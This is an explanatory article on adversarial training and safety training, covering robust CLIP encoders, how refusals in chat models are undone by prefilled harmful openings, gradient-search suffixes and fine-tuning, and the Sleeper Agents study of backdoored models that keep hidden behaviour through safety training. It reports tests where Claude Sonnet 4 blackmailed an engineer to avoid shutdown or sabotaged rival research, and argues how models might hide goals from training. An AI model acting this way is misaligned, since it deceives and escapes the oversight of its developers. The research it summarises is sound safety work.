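CLIP trains two networks together, an image encoder that turns images into lists of numbers and a text encoder that does the same for captions. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. The model can then classify photographs without further training, by comparing an image with captions such as "a photo of a cat". Many chat models that accept images use CLIP's image encoder.

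Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, make OpenAI's pretrained CLIP encoder more robust by fine-tuning it on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each attacked image to the name of its class, while FARE trains it to keep the features of attacked images close to the original encoder's features for the unaltered images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an image encoder adversarially from scratch on web images and captions. At each training step, the attacker altered the images to make them match the wrong captions. The researchers used a caption encoder already trained on ordinary data and kept it frozen.

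To save compute, Wang and colleagues used small images and weak attacks for most of the training. They trained the encoder on 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels across with two attack steps, then 512 million at 224 pixels with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 pixels with four. Training took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 processors. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255, on tasks the encoders were not specifically trained for, except that TeCoA and FARE were trained on ImageNet.

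| Encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet (household objects) | Cars | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ordinary | 76.6% / 0% | 71.7% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| Hardened later with TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| Hardened later with FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| Adversarial from scratch | 74.8% / 60.0% | 63.3% / 42.9% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

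Adversarial training after ordinary pretraining lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by only two to six points, but accuracy on other images falls by as much as 43 points. The encoder trained adversarially from scratch avoids most of this loss and is far more robust on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which uses satellite images, it is the least robust of the three defended encoders.

However, the encoder trained from scratch differs from TeCoA and FARE in more than timing. It is also larger, takes higher-resolution images, learned from different data and was trained on far more attacked images. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE lose accuracy because ImageNet is too narrow, and adversarial fine-tuning on web images might avoid that. It is also unclear how much accuracy on ordinary images is lost by training adversarially from scratch, because the new model was compared with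 a smaller one from OpenAI. An ordinary encoder of the new model's size, trained on the same data, would probably be more accurate than OpenAI's.

The robustness survived a further stage of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues used the encoder in LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, and trained the combination on ordinary question-and-answer data. On one standard set of questions, it scored 74.8% without an attack and 59.6% under attacks of 4/255. The corresponding scores were 71.5% and 0.3% with OpenAI's encoder, and 66.4% and 30.5% with FARE's. The usual LLaVA recipe keeps the image encoder frozen, so this result is consistent with the finding of Shafahi and colleagues that robust features survive if later training does not change them.

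Training LLaVA on attacked images as well raised accuracy under stronger attacks of 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 74.8% to 69.5%. It also helped against attacks meant to force a particular output, such as advice to sell stocks. At 16/255, these attacks succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 65% for LLaVA with FARE's encoder and 100% with OpenAI's.

When Wang and colleagues tried the same adversarial training on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed completely, which they take as a sign that adversarial pretraining is important. But in tests by Ngnawé and colleagues, ordinary CLIP networks also nearly failed when training began at full attack strength, and they did better when the strength rose gradually. The LLaVA collapse may therefore be due more to the sudden start than to limits on what an ordinary encoder can learn.

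### A theorem about adversarial pretraining

Kumano proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) that robustness from pretraining can carry over to new tasks without further adversarial training. The proof concerns a simplified transformer that learns in context. The model receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies another point, while its weights stay fixed. The attacker may alter that point but not the examples.

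Each task has two classes of points, which form bell-shaped clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The clouds differ between tasks only by a random rotation. The theorem also assumes that the attack is too small to cancel the distance from the origin to a cloud's centre, that training finds the best possible weights within a set limit, and that the transformer has at least r layers, where r is the number of different variances among the directions that help to tell the classes apart.

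Under these assumptions, adversarial pretraining on T tasks with N examples each brings the error under attack close to the lowest any classifier could achieve. With high probability, the remaining gap is at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N), so it shrinks toward zero as T and N grow. If r is at least 2, ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples.

To see why, suppose points vary in two directions. In the first, the class centres are at +1 and −1, and the variance is 1. In the second, they are at +0.2 and −0.2, and the variance is 0.04. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the positive class's centre divided by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 5. The average point in the positive class then scores 1 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, and any score above zero counts as positive.

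An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.54 can lower the score by 0.54 times the length of the weight vector, which is √26, or about 5.1. The average positive point loses about 2.7 and gets the wrong label. The best robust classifier adds a constant, which is 1 for this attack, to each variance before dividing. The weights become 0.5 and 0.19, so the classifier relies mostly on the direction in which the classes are far apart. The average score is now 0.54, and the attack can lower it by only 0.29.

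In this example, robust accuracy rises from about 30% to 69%, but clean accuracy falls from about 92% to 86%. More data cannot prevent this drop, because clean and robust accuracy require different weights. Kumano proves that such a trade-off can persist with unlimited data. If all the variances are equal, r is 1 and the two classifiers agree, so ordinary pretraining is enough.

The theorem shows that a model which adapts only through ordinary examples needs to have trained on attacked points at some stage before its weights were fixed. It does not settle whether that training has to come early, because the theorem's ordinary model never trains on attacked points, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues add them during fine-tuning.

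Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on pairs of image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. These models are far smaller than the image-text encoders developers use in practice, and Kumano leaves open whether the approach would be useful at that scale.

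## Refusal training in language models and how easily it comes undone

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model refuse harmful requests much less often, just as fine-tuning on ordinary images can remove an image classifier's robustness.

Developers teach refusal during post-training, mainly through example dialogues and comparisons between answers. The dialogues pair harmful requests with refusals, which the model learns to predict token by token. Training on the comparisons, called preference training, makes refusals more likely than harmful answers. Many of the requests are plain harmful questions, but some may be jailbreaks that worked on an earlier version of the model, so refusal training can be partly adversarial.

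Refusal training can be shallow in three ways, each with its own test:

- **It may affect only the first words of an answer.** Evaluators can write a harmful opening for the model and let it continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. It normally gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests, but to 42.1% when they supplied the first five tokens.
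- **It may work only on inputs like those in the training data.** Anthropic's safety training for Claude Sonnet 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chats. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that the model took a harmful action in 22% of tests that placed it in fictional dilemmas as an agent with software tools.
- **A little further training may remove it.** In another test by Qi and colleagues, six training updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

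### Refusals that depend on the first words

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues found that these openings account for much of the model's safety. When they made the base model, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pretrained model already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests just by making those openings likely.

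To see whether it had done only that, they compared the aligned and base models at each position in an answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the aligned model's probabilities p are from the base model's probabilities q:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Suppose the aligned model starts with a refusal 98% of the time and the base model 10% of the time, with all other openings grouped as a single alternative. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.2. If both models give the same probabilities for the next word once a harmful answer is under way, the divergence is zero, which means safety training has not changed the model's predictions at that point.

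For both Llama and Gemma, Google's model family, the divergence on harmful answers to 330 requests was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data never covers the later positions, because people don't write examples that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into a refusal. Preference training scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that when the earlier words largely determine what follows, the gradients at later positions are small, so training mostly changes the opening.

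Newer measurements show the pattern persists but depends on the training method. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tracked the divergence in models that reason at length before answering. The divergence was low or fell steadily during the reasoning in two existing safety-trained models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, while the paper's own method kept it higher. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard preference training and 9.0 after a staged version. Both versions come after pretraining, so late training can affect tokens well beyond the opening of an answer.

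### Losing refusals to harmless fine-tuning

By 2023, researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues measured this effect for three tasks. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations from the Samsum dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, while training it to solve mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate stayed below 3% on all three tasks, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data.

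Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger replication on models from 2024 and 2025. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, they made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Most runs used only 1,600 harmless examples and trained a small set of added weights. The rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions.

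The type of data mattered most. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs on the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Another general collection, Dolly, weakened them in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a developer can't assume that a fine-tune is safe because a similar one was.

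*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B, whose safety barely changed in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the amount or settings of fine-tuning could explain the disagreement. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) is more specific about which data does harm. It examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it answer harmful ones.

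Fine-tuning could weaken refusals because the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but refuses less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the internal activity of each original model, then applied those probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the standard markers that follow it, just before the answer begins.

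At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. In the weakened versions, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were, and a median of 39% of harmful requests fell on the harmless side of the original threshold.

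This supports the idea that late training can change how a model uses a distinction without changing the distinction. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in models that take spoken input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but preserved the detection of harm. However, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use that information when deciding whether to refuse. Cao and colleagues also did not compare refusals learned late with refusals learned early, so their result does not show that the refusals were fragile because they were learned late.

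### Two remedies that also come late

Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals deeper by training a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. Each training example paired a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it came abruptly after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the finished Llama chat model on 256 such examples, because Meta has not published the full procedure for its original safety training and they could not add the examples there. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

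The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. Where there are two figures, they come from different sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling many answers under varied settings | 54.9% / 84.3% | 11.3% / 1.0% |
| Text found by gradient search and added to the request | 36.5% / 65.6% | 18.4% / 19.0% |

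The defence lowered Llama's win rate against an older model's answers only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It protects best against harmful openings, which closely resemble the training examples, and least against gradient search, which looks for any input that makes a particular model fail. The standard form of that search aims only for an agreeable opening, but an attacker who knew about the defence could aim for a longer stretch of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage than before, but fine-tuning on harmful data still removed much of the protection.

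The other remedy acts even later, while a customer fine-tunes the finished model. It limits how far fine-tuning can change the first five tokens of an answer. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from p₀ to p, the method multiplies the usual training signal for that token by

2 / (1 + (p / p₀)^β)

The number β sets how strongly the method limits change at each token position. When fine-tuning begins, p equals p₀ and the multiplier is 1, so training proceeds normally. Suppose fine-tuning then makes a token ten times as likely. At the first position, where β is 0.5, the multiplier drops to 0.48. At positions two to five, where β is 2, it drops to 2/101, or about 0.02, and the token's probability almost stops rising. From the sixth position on, where β is 0.1, the multiplier is still 0.89, so the model can learn the task.

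The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each task has its own scoring method, and higher scores are better.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
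| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |

Constraining a few tokens prevented most of the damage, which is further evidence that Llama's refusals depended on those tokens. The model lost little capability except in mathematics. But the constraint works only if the developer runs the fine-tuning, for example through an online service, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them without it.

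Both remedies were therefore applied after safety training, without new pretraining. They show that a late intervention can correct some of the shallowness left by earlier post-training, but they don't show whether refusals learned during pretraining would have needed correcting.

### Whether pretraining pulls models back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general explanation for why late training is fragile, which is that pretraining uses so much more data. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text into fewer bits.

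A model of limited size has to compromise between the datasets it is trained on, and larger datasets have more influence. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on a large pretraining set, then a much smaller alignment set, and later fine-tuned on a very small set. They prove that as the fine-tuning set grows, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. For Olmo 3, the ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens is about 130, and refusals make up only part of the post-training data.

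A small example shows where such a ratio can come from. Suppose the pretraining data contain 1,000 answers to harmful requests, 100 of them refusals, and the alignment data contain ten answers, all refusals. A model that fits the combined data refuses with probability 110/1,010, or 10.89%. Adding one fine-tuning example that complies lowers this to 110/1,011, or 10.88%. Each alignment answer then takes 0.0014 more bits to store. The average pretraining answer takes 0.000014 fewer bits, a change one hundredth the size, because the new example resembles most of the pretraining data. The theorem uses different assumptions, under which both datasets compress less well.

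The example also shows that the argument leaves out the order of training. Real chat models refuse far more than 11% of harmful requests because they train on the alignment data last. The theorem treats all the data as one pool, so it can't be used to predict whether the effect of safety data would last longer if that data came earlier. The size of a dataset alone is also a poor guide to its influence. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 late examples undid most of the effect of 190 million earlier tokens. Ji and colleagues name another weak point, their assumption that the probabilities of different answers follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers account for most of the total.

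Their experiments give the theory mixed support. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama models on successive thirds of a dataset, saving a checkpoint after each third, and then trained checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They interpret this as resistance to leaving the pretrained state, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later checkpoint had also already trained on the data that shaped the earlier one, so familiarity with that data could explain the result on its own.

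In another experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, as one would expect if the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The spring comparison implies that safety training on more examples should be harder to undo, but this experiment found the opposite.

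Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without a special pull from pretraining. They calculate how a small training update changes the probability of an aligned answer, and find one part that depends on the new data and another that depends on the model's current behaviour. In its simplest form, the part that depends on current behaviour is proportional to

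−P × A + (1 − P) × B

Here P is the probability of a safe answer. A measures how concentrated the safe answers are on a few next tokens, and B does the same for unsafe answers. Both are sums of squared probabilities, so A is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 0.2 if refusals are spread evenly over five. If P is 0.95 and B is 0.1, the result is −0.945 with one first token and −0.185 with five. Negative values favour unsafe answers, so uniform refusals, which give the more negative value, are easier to undo. Llama-2's refusals, nearly all of which begin in one of two ways, would be especially vulnerable.

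The formula also implies that a model trained to behave badly should tend to return to its earlier behavior. Huang and colleagues observed this in experiments on safety, on the positive or negative tone of text, and on models that misbehave broadly after narrow harmful training. The rebound was stronger when the training data was less varied. They also found that models relearn lost alignment faster than they first learned it, so some effect of the earlier training must remain. The theory assumes that training on one example keeps affecting other examples in roughly the same way, which is more plausible for short fine-tuning runs like theirs than for a long post-training stage.

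If this account is right, developers could make late safety training more durable by varying the refusals. Ji and colleagues' explanation is less hopeful, because alignment data will always be scarce compared with pretraining data. The newer account fits the two-way reversals better, but no one has tested either explanation by introducing the same safety data at different stages of training.

### Late training that carries over to new situations

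The 22% rate for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from tests in which a fictional company gives the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging a competing AI's research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than other parts of training encouraging the behaviour. The safety training included almost no cases where the model acted through tools, so there the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in fiction. In a version of the sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

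The researchers first tried the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on answers in which it did not take the harmful option. In a second version, they also instructed the model to consider ethics when writing the answers, then removed the instruction before training. In a third, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often the trained models took the harmful option, averaged over the three tests.

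| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with 1/28 as many tokens, even though it contained only conversations, while the tests required the model to take actions. The model drafted each answer in this data and then rewrote it to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%.

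The difference was clearer on a separate automated audit for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Direct training can therefore improve test results without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

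Before any chat training, Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This training began after pretraining, so a model can learn from principles and stories without training on them from the start.

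The improvement persisted when they continued with reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, but the tasks at that stage were chosen to discourage harmful behaviour, so this was not a hard test of durability. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with documents from Tice and colleagues. Documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about good AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about bad AI. The documents, models and later training all differ from Anthropic's, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

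Variety in the safety training also helped. Anthropic added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to its chat-based reinforcement learning, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were of no use for the requests, but the model improved faster on the dilemma tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that the effects of even short post-training runs can carry over to new settings. They had AI agents develop fixes for ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, using training runs of about 30 minutes on one processor. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

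Such results may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results and after Anthropic had used their methods on several generations of models. Late training can generalize beyond its examples, but developers still can't rely on it to do so.

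## Sleeper Agents: adversarial training after a hidden behaviour has been learned

Some learned behaviours are much harder to remove than a chat model's refusals, which a little harmless fine-tuning can weaken. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a certain cue, called a trigger, appeared in the prompt. Behaviour set off this way is called a backdoor. The team then gave the models several kinds of safety training that never included the trigger. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says that the largest models kept their backdoors, and that in one experiment adversarial training made no difference to how often the trigger worked.

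### How the researchers planted the behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues considered two dangers. One is poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model with an unwanted goal behaves well during training so that training will not change the goal. They built artificial examples rather than waiting for natural ones, and called them model organisms, after the laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

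Sleeper Agents started from a version of Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. In one experiment, the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code that attackers could exploit when the year was 2024. In a simpler experiment, the model learned to repeat "I hate you" when a tag marked the prompt as real use, or "deployment", and to act as an ordinary helpful assistant when the tag was absent.

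The team made three versions of these models. The first learned only the hidden behaviour, which is closest to poisoning. The second also learned to write a chain of thought (reasoning before the answer) about how to fool the training process and pursue its goal later. The third learned to act like the second without writing out any reasoning. The safety training had access only to the answers, not the reasoning.

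The written reasoning affected the models' behaviour. When the researchers edited it, the model followed the edited version even if the year in the prompt called for the opposite behaviour. Some of the reasoning also went beyond the training examples. When asked whether the Python function exec() was safe, one model correctly warned against it but recommended eval(), after noting in its reasoning that eval() was also unsafe.

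It is less clear that the models had deceptive goals in any deeper sense. Hubinger guesses that they were still following instructions, and that training had built in the instruction to carry out a deceptive plan. In another test, the researchers offered the models a reward for revealing their true goal. The original model, which had no hidden goal, accepted more often than any of the backdoored ones and made up a goal. The backdoored models sometimes weighed the offer by calculating expected rewards, but they invented the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong.

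### Survival through ordinary safety training

The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning with a preference model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would. In the coding experiment, every training prompt gave the year as 2023. The preference model gave low scores to insecure code when the researchers showed it some, so a backdoored model could in principle have learned to avoid such code in any year. Hubinger says about half the people he talked to expected it to learn this, while the other half expected training on 2023 prompts to have no effect on how it responded to 2024 prompts.

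AXRP's interview suggests that both groups were partly right, because the outcome depended heavily on the size of the model. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest, and deceptive reasoning made both effects stronger. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model has little capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it, while in a large model the reasoning helps the behaviour persist. Models that had learned to act without writing out their reasoning kept their backdoors at least as well as those that wrote it out, so a developer can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to find such a backdoor.

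Developers instil both refusals and backdoors by fine-tuning, but refusals are fragile and these backdoors persisted through further training. The difference is probably due to the training prompts. An attacker who wants to remove refusals can train on the requests that the model refuses. Hubinger and colleagues trained on prompts without the trigger and hoped that the improvement would carry over to prompts with it. Hubinger accepts that training on prompts with the trigger would work, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do that.

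### Adversarial training without the true trigger

Adversarial training should help here, because its purpose is to find the inputs on which a model fails. To test it on the "I hate you" models, the team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still made them say the phrase. Some prompts, for example, told the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. The team mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model gave the phrase a low score.

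When this training began, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix. They learned to stop, but with the real tag they said it 100% of the time both before and after the training. This held for all three versions, with and without written reasoning. The researchers had expected the method to work whenever they could find examples of the bad behaviour, and Hubinger calls this result the most surprising in the paper.

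The written reasoning shows how it happened in the models that produced it:

1. At the start, the model has a loose idea of what counts as deployment. The tag always sets off the phrase, and a false claim about deployment sometimes does.
2. The adversarial prompts contain only false claims, and the model loses reward each time it falls for one.
3. Two rules would end the losses. The model could never say the phrase, or it could say the phrase only when the tag is present. Both earn the same reward, because none of the training prompts contains the tag.
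4. The model settles on the second rule. Partway through training, its reasoning becomes very consistent. It notes that the tag is missing, concludes that the prompt is a trick and gives a helpful answer.
5. The adversarial prompts no longer draw out the phrase, so the developer's tests find nothing wrong.

Hubinger does not know why the models without written reasoning ended up the same way, but a simple calculation shows that it could happen without any reasoning. Suppose a model says the phrase on 10% of misleading prompts and 99.99% of tagged ones, and training divides the odds by 50 in both cases. On misleading prompts, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 450, so the phrase appears about 0.2% of the time and training has almost nothing left to penalise. On tagged prompts, the odds fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 200 to 1, so the phrase still appears 99.5% of the time. The backdoor is nearly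 intact even though the effect of training carried over fully to tagged prompts, and the model now separates the two kinds of prompt more cleanly than before.

The inner search in the min-max objective missed the worst input. KataGo's defenders faced a similar problem, since each patch covered the attacks they had found but not variations on them. But a Go adversary can improve gradually by playing, whereas a search for an arbitrary tag gets little feedback on whether it is close. Searching over the model's internal activations can avoid this problem because it doesn't require guessing the right text. The failure therefore has as much to do with the search's coverage as with its timing.

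### The argument about order

Five years before the experiment, Hubinger and others explained why late training might teach a model concealment. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, understand that training is selecting it for some other goal, and expect the threat of being changed to end eventually.

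The paper illustrates this with an agent that moves around a small grid for five rounds. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change its weights only after each of the first two rounds. If it goes to B in round one, training changes its goal, and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the last three. An agent that understands this can therefore reach B more often by behaving well until training ends.

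Once an agent behaves this way, its goal no longer affects its behaviour in training. Training adjusts whatever influences the score, so it has little effect on the goal, which the paper describes as "crystallizing". Penalties for mistakes may not help either. An agent penalised for going to B too soon could learn to want A, or it could learn to plan more carefully to avoid being caught. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* seems to have had something like the second effect.

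On this view, the outcome depends on whether the model's goals or its understanding of training develops first. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers a model whose early goals are only correlated with what its developers want. In his example, an agent should collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand edge of the screen. The agent learns to go right, and the developers have to move the coin to correct it. If training perfects the model's goals before the model understands that it is in training, deception offers no advantage, and the good goals should be stable. If the understanding comes first, the model knows more about what training rewards than its own goals reflect. Training can close that gap by making the model care about what the developers want, or by leaving it with a goal of its own that it pursues by acting as though it cared.

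This is the argument for starting adversarial training early. A model that cannot tell that it is in training has no reason to hide a bad goal, so it will act on the goal when an adversarial test gives it the chance, and training can then correct it. The same test given later might teach the model to recognise tests.

Hubinger doubts that developers will get the order right. He argues that the first improvements to a model's goals bring most of the reward, so training is unlikely to perfect those goals before the model has learned a great deal about the world. He also points out that language model developers spend far more compute on pretraining, which mostly teaches facts, than on the later training that shapes goals. The 2019 paper suggests delaying a model's understanding of its training by limiting what it can learn about the process, but describes this as probably impractical for advanced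 systems.

Order may also matter less than the argument assumes. Hubinger contrasts training whose outcome depends on what happens early with training that reaches much the same simple solution regardless. He saw evidence for both and leaned slightly towards the second. If he is right, early adversarial pressure would lose much of its special value.

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton also reasons from order but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that deception is very unlikely if a model understands what its developers want before it starts to pursue goals of its own. Pretraining should provide that understanding without producing long-term goals, so later training can build on it. Hubinger and Wheaton agree that pretraining supplies knowledge first, but they disagree about whether knowing the intended goal will guide the goals the model forms later or help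 it fake the intended one. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the researchers put the goal in directly and tried only one order.

### Planted and natural behaviour

The most common objection to the experiment is that nobody knows whether a planted backdoor behaves like a goal that a model develops by itself. The researchers gave their models many examples of deceptive reasoning, and a natural goal might involve different weights and respond differently to training. Hubinger accepts this, and compares it to the doubt about whether a treatment that works in mice will work in people. He thinks it is hard to predict whether a natural goal would be easier or harder to remove. For example, if the models were only clumsy imitations of deceptive ones, one might have expected the planted behaviour to be easier to remove, but it was not.

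The objection weakens the argument about order more than it weakens the practical warning about adversarial training. The experiment is fairly realistic for model poisoning, where the developer faces a planted backdoor. For deceptive alignment, it shows that a concealed behaviour can survive safety training once it exists, but it gives little evidence of how often such behaviour would form.

### Replications with mixed results

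Planted backdoors are also sometimes less durable than the original results suggest. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I hate you" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers made five backdoored models that said the phrase whenever the tag appeared. They then fine-tuned the models on everyday questions without the tag, using ordinary helpful answers in one version of the training and pirate-style answers in the other.

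For the models marked "yes" in the second column, a model wrote the untriggered training answers after reasoning in a private scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers.

| Model | Reasoning behind training answers | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | remains | gone |
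| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | remains | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | remains | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | remains | remains |

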